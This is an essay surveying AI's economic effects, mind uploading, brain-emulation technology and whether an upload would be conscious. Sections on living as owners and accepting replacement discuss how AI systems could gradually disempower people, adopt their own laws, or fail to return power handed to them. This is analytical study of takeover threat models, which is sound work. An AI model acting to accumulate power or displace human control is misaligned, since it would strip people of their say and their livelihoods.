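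### When comparative advantage helps

Economists often reassure people that they will always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose an AI system can produce 1,000 reports or 100 designs in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each design it makes, while the person gives up only one. Both therefore gain if the person makes designs and trades them for reports.

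This secures the person a job, but not a good wage. An hour of the person's work saves the AI 36 seconds. The person can therefore earn up to $50 an hour if the AI costs $5,000 an hour to run, but only up to 5 cents if it costs $5.

Comparative advantage therefore protects people while AI is scarce and expensive, but not once AI is cheap to copy. It also protects people who can afford to refuse the trade. Someone with land and tools can always produce for themselves, as in Restrepo's zone, but a tenant with no savings cannot. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* compares us to horses, which we still keep for entertainment, though in far smaller numbers than before the car. Unlike horses, people can own land, and whether they fare better depends a good deal on what they own.

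Customers may also value having a human do the work. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, starts its list of candidates with the "relational sector", work in which the human relationship is part of what people buy. Restrepo doubts that this is a barrier. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a tireless team of superhuman experts was available. His argument is persuasive for therapy, where the patient wants to get better, but much less so for a football match or a wedding toast, where a machine would supply something different. Pay for such work could rise without limit if people still had money to spend on it.

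### Uploading would not protect wages

Chalmers recommended integration to avoid inferiority, but becoming software could make matters worse for people who work for a living. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined a contract lawyer who has become an upload. She would agree to be copied as long as the copy's life seemed worth living, and each copy would already be fully trained. If even a few lawyers thought this way, they would keep making copies until pay fell to the lowest wage any of them would accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of one person.

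In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson says the wage in each job would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. Even expensive training would add little to the wage if many copies shared it. If a million copies shared a million dollars of training and each worked 10,000 hours, it would add a hundredth of a cent per hour.

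Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) works out the scenario in detail, using "em" to mean a brain emulation. Ems work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day for pay near subsistence, although their virtual surroundings are beautiful and they feel no hunger. Most are temporary copies that end after a short task. Biological humans earn no wages, but those who own assets grow rich because the economy doubles every few weeks. Hanson compares biological humans to retirees, whom we rarely kill or rob.

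Hanson's scenario reverses Chalmers's ranking for anyone without capital. The people who left biology do the work, while those who stayed biological live comfortably at the margins. In 1994 Hanson described the descendants of those who stayed as "a rich but marginalized lineage".

He also assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulation arrived. AI has advanced much faster. An emulated lawyer would now compete with many AI systems that can do many jobs without running a whole human mind, so the prospects for ems look worse than they do in his book.

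### Living as owners

If wages no longer support people, they could live on what they own. The economist Bryan Caplan, after a conversation with Hanson, summed up their agreement on Econlib: humans would go on consuming well above subsistence, while the machines, which would vastly outnumber them, would earn only enough to subsist. Mechanize's *Life after work* argues that under full automation even a small amount of capital would be enough for a comfortable retirement. Mechanize's business is automating work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it concedes that people who start with almost nothing might starve without help. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns.

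Such arrangements last only if the machines, or whoever controls them, respect them. Hanson argued in 1994 that they would have reason to, just as short people have reason not to kill all the tall people. The short people would then have to worry about which group came next, and some of their close friends are tall. He therefore advised giving uploads full membership of human society, with the same banks, loans and laws.

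This works best between groups of similar strength that need the same institutions. Hanson made a related proposal, that AI systems should above all be law-abiding. Chalmers replied that much more powerful systems might adopt their own laws, which might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their protection without a machine revolt. It argues that economies and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because they depend on human workers, customers and taxpayers. A firm that keeps close human oversight will lose business to one that lets AI make faster decisions. Workers and students will stop learning skills that machines are about to acquire, which makes the machines more necessary. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to listen to its citizens.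 Companies that gain from the change can spend some of their profits to influence politics and culture, so each loss makes the next one harder to resist.

Disempowerment could take two forms. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their say over what the economy produces, and growth may hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

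This supports the fourth premise better than Chalmers's remark about speed does, because it explains how humans who were inferior to machines but comfortable could lose that comfort over time. However, it doesn't favour merging, because a partly human workforce that cost more than a purely artificial one would face the same pressure.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the story leaves out resistance. He points out that its feedback loops all make the danger worse, as though people would watch their position slip and never organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people then decide whether to walk through. He adds that beliefs about AI have effects of their own, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a solvent bank. Expecting a singularity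 could therefore cause upheaval before any machine did.

He is right that forecasts go wrong when they leave out choice. Von Foerster's population formula failed because people chose to have smaller families. But people can fight and still lose. Kulveit and colleagues observe that strikes lose their force when employers can use AI instead, which suggests that people have the most leverage now, while the economy still needs them.

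Some people would rather rely on the AI systems themselves. According to Torres, people in the scenario *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, hand power to AI systems that have shown themselves trustworthy. This would satisfy Chalmers's condition that the machines value our happiness. If the systems could not or would not return the power, the outcome would depend on people having judged them correctly the first time.

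### What would be left of the human in a merge?

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without a faster "fusion of man and machine". Chalmers's sixth premise poses a problem for a merge that keeps the living brain. If a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's middle estimate, joined a machine that performs 10¹⁸, the brain would supply about 0.1% of the total, and its share would shrink with every upgrade to the machine.

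A brain joined to a machine can still be in charge even if it is a small part of the pair, but people make deliberate choices at roughly ten bits per second, so the machine would have to make nearly all the decisions itself. Wherever speed mattered, a pair that waited for the brain would lose to a rival that didn't.

If the brain only sets the goals, a separate AI that faithfully served its owner would do almost as well, without surgery. A faster link between brain and machine would not remove the brain's own limit. Replacing the brain with software might remove it, if that is possible, but Moravec himself thought that a mind rebuilt to keep pace with AI would no longer be human.

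### Could people refuse the race?

Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge of humans and machines probably could not be stopped, because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. Human cloning is a possible counterexample, since scientists have cloned monkeys but nobody is known to have cloned a human. It is a weak one because a cloned person would give no country an advantage, whereas a powerful AI might. Altman ended his essay by calling for worldwide coordination, and governments able to coordinate well enough to manage a merge could presumably coordinate to slow one down.

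Hanson opposed delaying uploads. Without a world government, he wrote, some country would develop them anyway. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so the transition would be more abrupt and the first people to upload would have a bigger lead. He preferred to tax uploads and their copies and to compensate people who lost out, though he admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. *Humanity's Next Leap* warns that strict limits would require government surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale.

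The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Torres quotes, objects to a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI because it would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". None of this rules out slower AI development, which would give people time to spread ownership and write laws while their labour is still needed. The argument from competition is strongest against a person or country that refuses alone, and it weakens as more people refuse together.

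### Would anyone miss us?

Chalmers's other objection to inferiority was that it would diminish the significance of human lives. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in a fully automated economy "we would not be missed". Sterri notes in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that people get meaning, mastery, belonging and status from their work, as well as income.

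These goods differ in how much they depend on being the best. A pianist can master a sonata that a machine plays better, and a choir can give its members somewhere to belong even if it sings badly. Status and the sense of being needed are more vulnerable to machines, because they depend on what others can do. Even so, the economy would barely change if any one of today's workers stopped working. Most people matter because particular people would miss them, and a faster machine does not obviously change that. A society that has taught people to measure themselves by their jobs would still face a painful adjustment.

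Merging with machines would not clearly restore the lost significance either. A merged mind would be one of billions, all equally capable and able to copy themselves, so it would be at least as easy to replace as a worker is today.

### Accepting replacement

Some people deny that human extinction, or at least the end of human dominance, would be bad. Moravec sees the machines as our children, and parents do not usually think it a tragedy when their children outlive and outdo them. People already pass on far more through culture than through genes, so machines that inherit our knowledge and carry it further would be our descendants in the way that matters most.

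Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025) that control will inevitably pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. He reasons that humanity has no common view of how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time acquire the most resources and power. He thinks we can choose whether to regard these successors as offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified. According to Torres, Google co-founder Larry Page goes further and holds that the outcome is almost certain to be good if we let digital minds be free.

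Someone who values knowledge, joy or beauty wherever they occur has no obvious reason to insist that the beings who have them be made of cells. Chalmers saw the self-interested case for emulating and enhancing humans, but allowed that the moral comparison between doing that and creating "an objectively better species" could go either way.

But the fact that something is inevitable is no reason to approve of it, and the comparison with children is weaker than it looks. Parents spend years shaping what their children care about, and children rarely need their parents' land while the parents are still living on it. Parents also don't doubt that their children have experiences. If biological naturalism is right, digital successors might have none, and so could not benefit from what they inherit.

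Page's confidence also seems to depend on the view, which Chalmers traces to Kant, that sufficiently rational minds will be moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a mind of any intelligence can have any goals. If Hume is right, machines that valued scientific progress but were indifferent to people could not be relied on to keep people alive.

Even if the succession view is right, it gives nobody a reason to upload. If machines are worthy heirs, people can live out their biological lives and leave the future to the machines.

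## Could a human mind be moved out of the brain?

Advocates of uploading have proposed three ways to move a mind out of the brain. An implant could connect the brain to a computer more and more closely. A surgeon could replace the brain with electronics bit by bit. Or technicians could preserve a brain at death, scan it and build a working model from the scan. So far, a small number of people use implants, nobody has tried gradual replacement, and the largest brain mapped completely is a fly's.

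### Implants

A brain–computer interface reads electrical signals from neurons and turns them into commands for a machine. Most long-term human implants have been Utah arrays, grids of 96 stiff silicon electrodes that usually pick up well under 150 separate neurons. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, uses a robot to insert 64 flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three users, all paralysed in their arms and legs, who had used the implant for more than 4,900 hours and could move a cursor at up to 8 bits per second. In one user, some threads slipped back after surgery, and engineers had to adjust the software to keep the implant working.

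At eight bits per second, someone who picks letters one at a time from a thirty-key screen can write about 20 words a minute, since each pick carries about 5 bits. Software that predicted English perfectly would raise that to nearly 100. Speech can also be decoded directly. In 2023 a team at Stanford University worked with a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of ALS, and turned her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong.

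These are excellent results for someone who cannot type or talk. But they are already close to the roughly ten bits per second at which people seem to make deliberate choices, so a better implant of this kind would give a healthy person little that a keyboard doesn't.

The cloud-connected cortex that Kurzweil forecasts for 2045 requires much more. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Getting from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to one per neuron would take 24 doublings, or one every ten months until 2045. The number of neurons that researchers could record at once with electrodes rose from a few hundred in 2008 to several thousand in 2025, which is three or four doublings in seventeen years. The link may not need to reach every neuron, but even one electrode per thousand neurons would take 14 doublings, or about seventy years at the past rate.

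The link would also have to send signals into the brain, and doctors are worse at that than at recording signals from it. Deep brain stimulation and magnetic stimulation affect large groups of neurons at once. Researchers can use light to switch on chosen neurons in mice, but only after adding genes to the cells, and they have no safe and precise way to switch on chosen neurons in people.

### Moravec's surgeon and its successors

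Moravec wanted to move the mind out of the brain while the patient stayed awake. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (Strout, 1994) summarises the operation. A robot surgeon's arm branches into finer and finer arms, ending in billions of nanometre-scale fingers. The fingers expose the outermost brain cells, close the blood vessels and measure the electrical and chemical activity of every exposed cell. A computer works out what the cells are doing and simulates it. The robot then removes the cells, connects the tissue underneath to the simulation, and repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty. Strout liked the idea but added that "the complications here boggle the mind".

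The method does have one advantage, which is that the surgeon always works at the exposed surface and never has to see any deeper. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual cells in a living mouse only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres.

However, neurons cannot be removed in neat layers, because many send fibres far across the brain. Removing a cell at the surface also cuts connections deep inside, so the simulation would have to take over at those distant points too. The brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath. Surgeons who record from an exposed brain with fine probes lose signals because of this motion and need software to correct for it.

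Speed is an even harder problem. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a ten-hour operation would have to convert 2.4 million of them every second. If the robot watched each cell for one minute, it would have to watch more than 140 million at once. The record for watching neurons in mice is about a million at once, sampled twice a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes.

A minute of watching would probably be too short. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms, each with about 300 neurons, could predict the worms' brain activity for up to 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting about nine times as far ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The robot would also have to stimulate the cells, because different settings can produce the same activity and watching alone can't distinguish between them. The simulation would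 have to run in real time from the first layer onwards, since the remaining tissue would depend on its signals.

Later versions replace the surgeon with tiny machines. In one that Chalmers described in 2010, a device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and transfers the processing to an outside computer by radio. Converting the whole brain over ten years would mean replacing about 270 neurons a second, and the patient could get on with life in the meantime.

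But the devices would have to survive in living tissue for years on very little power. The brain uses 20 watts, or about a quarter of a nanowatt per neuron. If each device drew one nanowatt, 86 billion of them, one per neuron, would give off 86 watts inside the skull. Nobody has built anything close to this. Zanichelli and colleagues think nobody will soon record from every neuron in a mouse. They mention "neural dust", a proposal for very small implanted sensors, as a speculative exception.

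### Preserving and mapping a dead brain

Most practical work starts from a brain that is no longer alive. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford University, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation that researchers still use. It distinguishes a simulation, which need only match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the model would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

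The first step is to preserve the brain's structure before it decays. Biostasis is the field that tries to do this for people, in the hope of reviving them one day. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, invited 46 people who work in the field to answer a questionnaire, and 22 did. Most estimated that the chance of being able to trace 95 percent of synapses to their cells in a cooled but otherwise untreated brain would fall to 50 percent somewhere between three hours and five days after the heart stops.

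The respondents expected preservation to fail mainly because today's methods are inadequate even in ideal conditions, the patient is too far from a team, or the team does the job badly. The law adds to these problems by requiring biostasis teams to wait until a patient is legally dead, whereas laboratories routinely start preserving an animal's brain before it dies.

Technicians next slice the brain into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for its map of a fruit fly, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

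In 2026 researchers published connectomes, or wiring maps, of a fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes the first, which teams led by Harvard and Princeton published in June. They found that local circuits, rather than one command centre in the brain, control many of the fly's actions. If something similar holds for people, a scan of the brain alone would miss some of the circuits that control movement.

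The second, from a male fly, followed in September. It contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The next targets are young zebrafish and a small fish called Danionella, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

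| | Neurons | Recorded at once | Mapped | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | about half | whole nervous system, several animals | 136 detailed neurons steer a simulated body towards a chemical |
| Fly | 140,000 in the brain | most of the brain, without resolving every cell | whole nervous system, both sexes | whole brain with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | a small column of visual cortex |
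| Human | 86 billion | about 100 with one fine probe | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

Technicians can take as long as they like to map a preserved brain, so a bigger map mostly requires more money and microscopes. But they can only record neural activity in a living animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it permanently impossible to record every neuron in a human brain. Anyone who emulates a person will therefore have to infer how most of the neurons behaved from their structure.

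### The price of a map

Adjusted for inflation, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

Mapping the brain of a young zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres, costs about $10 million. Applying the same cost per neuron to a human brain would probably give too low an estimate, because human neurons are larger and have more connections. A human brain has about 15 million times the volume of the zebrafish's.

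| | Fly brain | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | over 50 million | roughly 260 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |
| Volume in cubic millimetres | 0.04 | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Images at 10-nanometre resolution, in terabytes | 80 | 1 million | 2 to 2.8 billion |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost at the zebrafish price per unit of volume | $5 million | $63 billion | $150 trillion |

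The mouse's synapse count assumes that the whole brain has the same synapse density as the one cubic millimetre of visual cortex mapped so far, where software found 523 million synapses. For the fly, International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* gives more than 300 million for the male, six times the figure for the female brain, though most of that gap probably comes from different ways of counting.

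The highest figure in the table is more than the world economy produces in a year. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron. The cost has halved about seven times in 39 years and would have to halve another thirteen times, which would take until the 2090s at the same pace.

Storage is less of an obstacle, since one compression method shrinks images of brain tissue up to 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction. Imaging is slower to improve. Scanning one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes working in parallel.

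### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A complete connectome would still not be enough to run a brain. Mineault (2026) lists what is missing in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each one is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily the receiving cell fires. Electron microscopes also reveal very little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors and ion channels the cells carry.

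A model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 predicted feeding and grooming surprisingly well, even though it gave all 127,400 neurons the same electrical properties. A neuron fired when its inputs reached a threshold, and the strength of a connection was its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain. The researchers set that constant so that stimulating the model's sugar sensors would activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. They then tested 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91 percent were right.

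This is good evidence that wiring determines a lot in a fly. But Shiu and colleagues tested reflex-like circuits that barely differ between flies, and Mineault points out that learning shapes function much more in a mammal's cortex. Anyone who uploads their mind would want to keep what they have learned, and the fly model was never tested on reproducing anything learned.

Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for forty years and still cannot emulate the worm, which is another reason for caution. In 2023 a team activated its neurons one at a time while watching the others, and measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Worms rely on such chemicals unusually heavily, so the problem may be smaller in mammals. Zanichelli and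 colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much these chemicals, particular proteins, direct electrical links between cells, and the brain's non-neuronal cells matter to a faithful emulation.

Biostasis practitioners are more confident. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and their strengths, rather than in molecular detail. They have reason to hope so, because their methods preserve structure best. But if Cook's speculation about molecules around DNA is right, a perfect map of the synapses could miss the memories.

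Researchers could settle much of this by training an animal, preserving its brain, and having someone who never saw the training read the memory from a map of the brain alone. Some practitioners doubted the value of preserved structure because such evidence is lacking.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a broader version of the same test. They want researchers to record activity, map the wiring and measure the molecules in the same individual, starting with worms, young fish and flies, to find out which details can be left out of a model. One team has already recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish for two hours, and others are now mapping that fish's brain.

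Expansion microscopy could supply the molecular detail. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which separates the tissue's parts enough for ordinary light microscopes to resolve them. They also attach labels to particular proteins. Researchers have labelled more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. A brain contains thousands of kinds of protein, so the method will work for emulation only if a small selection of them is enough.

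### Virtual flies

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems announced that it had put an emulated fly brain into a simulated body. The virtual fly walked, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl. Eon's co-founder called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The brain was essentially the 2024 model by Shiu, who now works for Eon and also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*. The new part was the link between brain and body, which Eon did not release with the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

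The link between a simulated brain and its body can produce behavior that viewers credit to the brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) fed sensory signals from a simulated fly body into the connectome of a worm, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the trained network.

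After the male fly's connectome came out, people on social media posted videos of virtual flies playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault checked the projects whose code he could find, and most did not run a full loop from the senses through the connectome to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it had learned one track and could not play others. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

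Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a good emulation. A more informative test is to disturb the model and the animal in the same way and compare the results. Shiu's team did this in 2024 by silencing neurons in the model and in living flies, so the older work is better evidence than the video.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, but current mapping projects aim to cover only 2 to 3 percent of one in about five years. Unless mapping speeds up enormously, Eon will have to guess most of the wiring, so it would be simulating a typical mouse brain rather than emulating a particular one.

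### Running the model

Computers are closer than brain data to what copying a human mind would require. Lu and colleagues have simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Their model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, so simulating a day of brain activity would take two to four months. The wiring came from brain scans that average over blocks of tissue three millimetres across, so the model matches a human brain in size but does not copy any particular person's brain.

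Memory and communication between chips limit brain simulation more than arithmetic speed does. One current chip can do the calculations for a whole mouse brain of simple neurons, but that model needs one to two terabytes of memory, or 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, and the chip has 288 gigabytes. At the same memory per neuron, a human brain would fill about 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. AI companies already run far larger clusters, but moving signals fast enough between thousands of chips remains difficult.

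A slow emulation would be tolerable for someone whose brain was scanned after death, because the simulated surroundings could run equally slowly. Moravec's surgeon could not use one, because the model has to keep pace with living tissue. These figures also assume that simple models of neurons are good enough. An emulation that had to follow individual molecules could need many orders of magnitude more computing power.

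The last step is to give the model a body. The most detailed virtual flies have more than 60 moving segments, and one can walk, fly and make rapid turns. An emulated person would need a far more complex body. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones and other chemical signals from the body, along with sights and sounds, among the inputs an emulation needs.

### Forecasts

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap was more a list of requirements than a prediction. They thought an emulation at the level of neurons and synapses would need modestly better microscopes, much more automation, ordinary progress in computing, and a special effort to infer how neurons and synapses function from their structure. The list has held up well, since microscopes, automation and computers have all improved a great deal while inferring function from structure is still unsolved.

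For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 specialists in early 2025 about computer systems with subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance that someone will have created one at 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected machine-learning systems to have it first. The 50 percent for 2050 covers every kind of computer system, so it is closer to an upper limit on the chance of a conscious brain emulation than an estimate of it. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously.

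The biostasis practitioners thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, ahead of molecular machines that would repair the preserved tissue. They disagreed about whether an emulation would count as reviving the patient. Five expected a major regulator to first approve a preservation procedure between 2060 and 2100, which was the most common estimate. Eight were unsure and two said never. If people who have chosen to work on brain preservation expect approval to take at least 35 years, an official route to uploading looks unlikely before 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

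### Would advanced AI shorten the timetable?

AI has already shortened the work of mapping a brain. When biologists in Cambridge set out to map the worm's neurons in the early 1970s, they bought a large computer, realised after about two years that it was far too weak, and traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers. International Business Times reports that the reconstruction of the male fly's neurons depended almost entirely on AI. One model filled the small gaps where slabs of tissue met, and another followed each neuron through the images.

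Better AI would help most with proofreading, which accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost of mapping mouse tissue with electron microscopes. If AI did all the proofreading for free, the total cost would fall about twentyfold. If the same proportions held for a human brain, mapping one would still cost between $430 billion and $7.5 trillion, nearly all of it for preparing and imaging tissue.

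AI might help engineers design faster microscopes. One light microscope that costs under $250,000 has imaged a whole expanded mouse brain in a day for each colour of label, though too coarsely to trace the wiring. Much faster imaging would do more to make mapping a whole brain feasible than perfect proofreading of the map would.

Experiments on living animals are harder to speed up. A mouse learns a maze at its own pace, and working out how structure determines function requires many recordings from many animals. Capable AI could plan those experiments and run them around the clock in automated laboratories. It could also extract more information from each recording, which might reduce the number researchers need.

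Very capable AI will almost certainly come before emulation of a human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing trends centre on the 2030s for AI that can do most economically valuable work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The field could grow a thousandfold if AI made expert labour cheap.

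But the same AI would remove much of the commercial reason to emulate people, including Hanson's copied lawyers. The remaining customers would be scientists and doctors who want to study brains, and people who hope to outlive their bodies, the only group that needs a copy of one particular person.

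## Would a person survive being uploaded?

A perfect emulation of someone's brain would have that person's memories, sense of humor and habits, and it would probably report that the upload had succeeded. It would report this even if it felt nothing, and even if the original person had died in the scanner. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, therefore asks both whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the original person. A conscious upload could still be a new person with the original's memories.

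### Replacing a brain piece by piece

A being is conscious if, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that being. There is something it is like to have a headache and presumably nothing it is like to be a stone, but nobody has an instrument that detects the difference. Chalmers concedes that we have no idea how a computer could be conscious, but adds that we have no idea how a brain could be either, and that he knows of no difference in principle that favours the brain.

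His main argument imagines surgeons who replace Dave's neurons one at a time with silicon devices. Each device responds to any signal exactly as its neuron would have, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. Dave behaves just as he would have without the surgery, and if he used to say he was conscious, he still does. By the time the last neuron has gone, one of three things must have happened to his experience:

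- It vanished suddenly, at one particular replacement. Chalmers suggests dividing that replacement into ten smaller ones and asking again. Either the loss spreads over the smaller steps, or swapping some tiny part of a single neuron ends a full mental life, which seems extremely unlikely.
- It faded. Halfway through, Dave might see only in black and white, or hear nothing, while still praising the red of a sunset and believing that nothing had changed. He would be a conscious person who reasons normally and is badly wrong about his own experience.
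- It stayed the same throughout.

Chalmers thinks the last possibility is by far the most plausible, in which case the silicon Dave is conscious.

A companion argument concerns the kind of experience Dave has. Suppose a switch could replace a region of his brain with a silicon duplicate and back again. If he saw red with the original region and blue with the duplicate, flipping the switch repeatedly would make his experience alternate between the two colours. He would not notice, because the rest of his brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers finds this too strange to believe, so he concludes that the duplicate would give Dave the same experiences as the original.

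Chalmers calls consciousness an "organizational invariant", meaning that systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same conscious states, whatever they are made of. A simulated computer really does compute because computing depends only on this pattern, whereas a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet because wetness also depends on the material. He therefore thinks a good enough simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious too.

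Critics say the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. John Danaher, writing for the IEET, suspects that the case against fading presupposes functionalism. The philosopher Ned Block makes a similar charge. If experience depends on the substrate, he argues, it will change as the substrate does, but the person need not experience the change. Psychologists have shown that people can miss large changes. In one experiment, a stranger asked passers-by for directions, and another person took the stranger's place while two men carried a door between the stranger and the passer-by. About half the passers-by did not notice.

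But those passers-by would have seen the difference if someone had pointed it out, whereas Dave would insist that he could see red however often anyone asked. A closer parallel is Anton's syndrome, in which people who have gone blind after brain damage deny that they are blind and describe things that aren't there. The syndrome shows that people can be badly wrong about their own experience, although these patients, unlike Dave, also bump into furniture.

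### The case for living matter

Searle, who named biological naturalism, held that brains cause consciousness much as stomachs cause digestion, and that a program could not produce either one just by running. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he considered silicon replacement and described an outcome that Chalmers leaves out. The patient goes blind as the surgery proceeds. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees, the patient hears their own voice answer, against their will, that it is red.

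Chalmers replied that nothing in the brain's activity would correspond to the patient's horror and desperate new thoughts, because the silicon parts pass on the same signals as the neurons did. This is awkward for Searle, who believed that changes in the mind come from changes in the brain.

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) offers the most developed recent version of the view. Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and he allows that life might not need carbon. He doubts that anyone could make the devices in Chalmers's story. Some of a neuron's spikes seem to protect it from a build-up of damaging chemicals as well as carry signals. Nitric oxide, which many neurons use for signalling, passes through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to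 detect it at an impractical number of places, as the philosopher Rosa Cao points out.

Seth also uses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation, which cannot be separated from the hardware that performs it. Ordinary computers use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that a program gives the same result on any machine. Brains use so little energy that they probably cannot do this. If brains compute at all, their computations may be mortal. *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026) uses the idea to argue against uploading, and criticizes optimists for assuming without examination that the uploaded system would be conscious.

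Seth's positive case starts from the theory that what we experience is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and the brain's guesses about them, which we feel as emotions and moods, help to keep the body alive. This self-maintenance extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries. A computer, like a car factory, makes other things but does not make itself. Seth concludes that we are conscious because we are things that must keep themselves going.

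Seth thinks intelligence, unlike consciousness, is largely a matter of what a system does, so an accurate enough simulation of reasoning may count as reasoning. A simulation of the processes behind consciousness would produce consciousness only if computation is enough for it. An upload could therefore write Dave's letters and manage his money while feeling nothing. Seth told the science magazine Nautilus that he might be wrong about this.

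Block's paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the physical mechanism that carries the pattern out. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck. Windows and biscuits are both fragile, but different molecular structures make them break. Consciousness might depend on the role or on the realizer, and most theories are based only on the role. A sophisticated AI system seems more likely to be conscious than a simple animal if roles matter most, but the animal seems more likely if biological realizers matter most.

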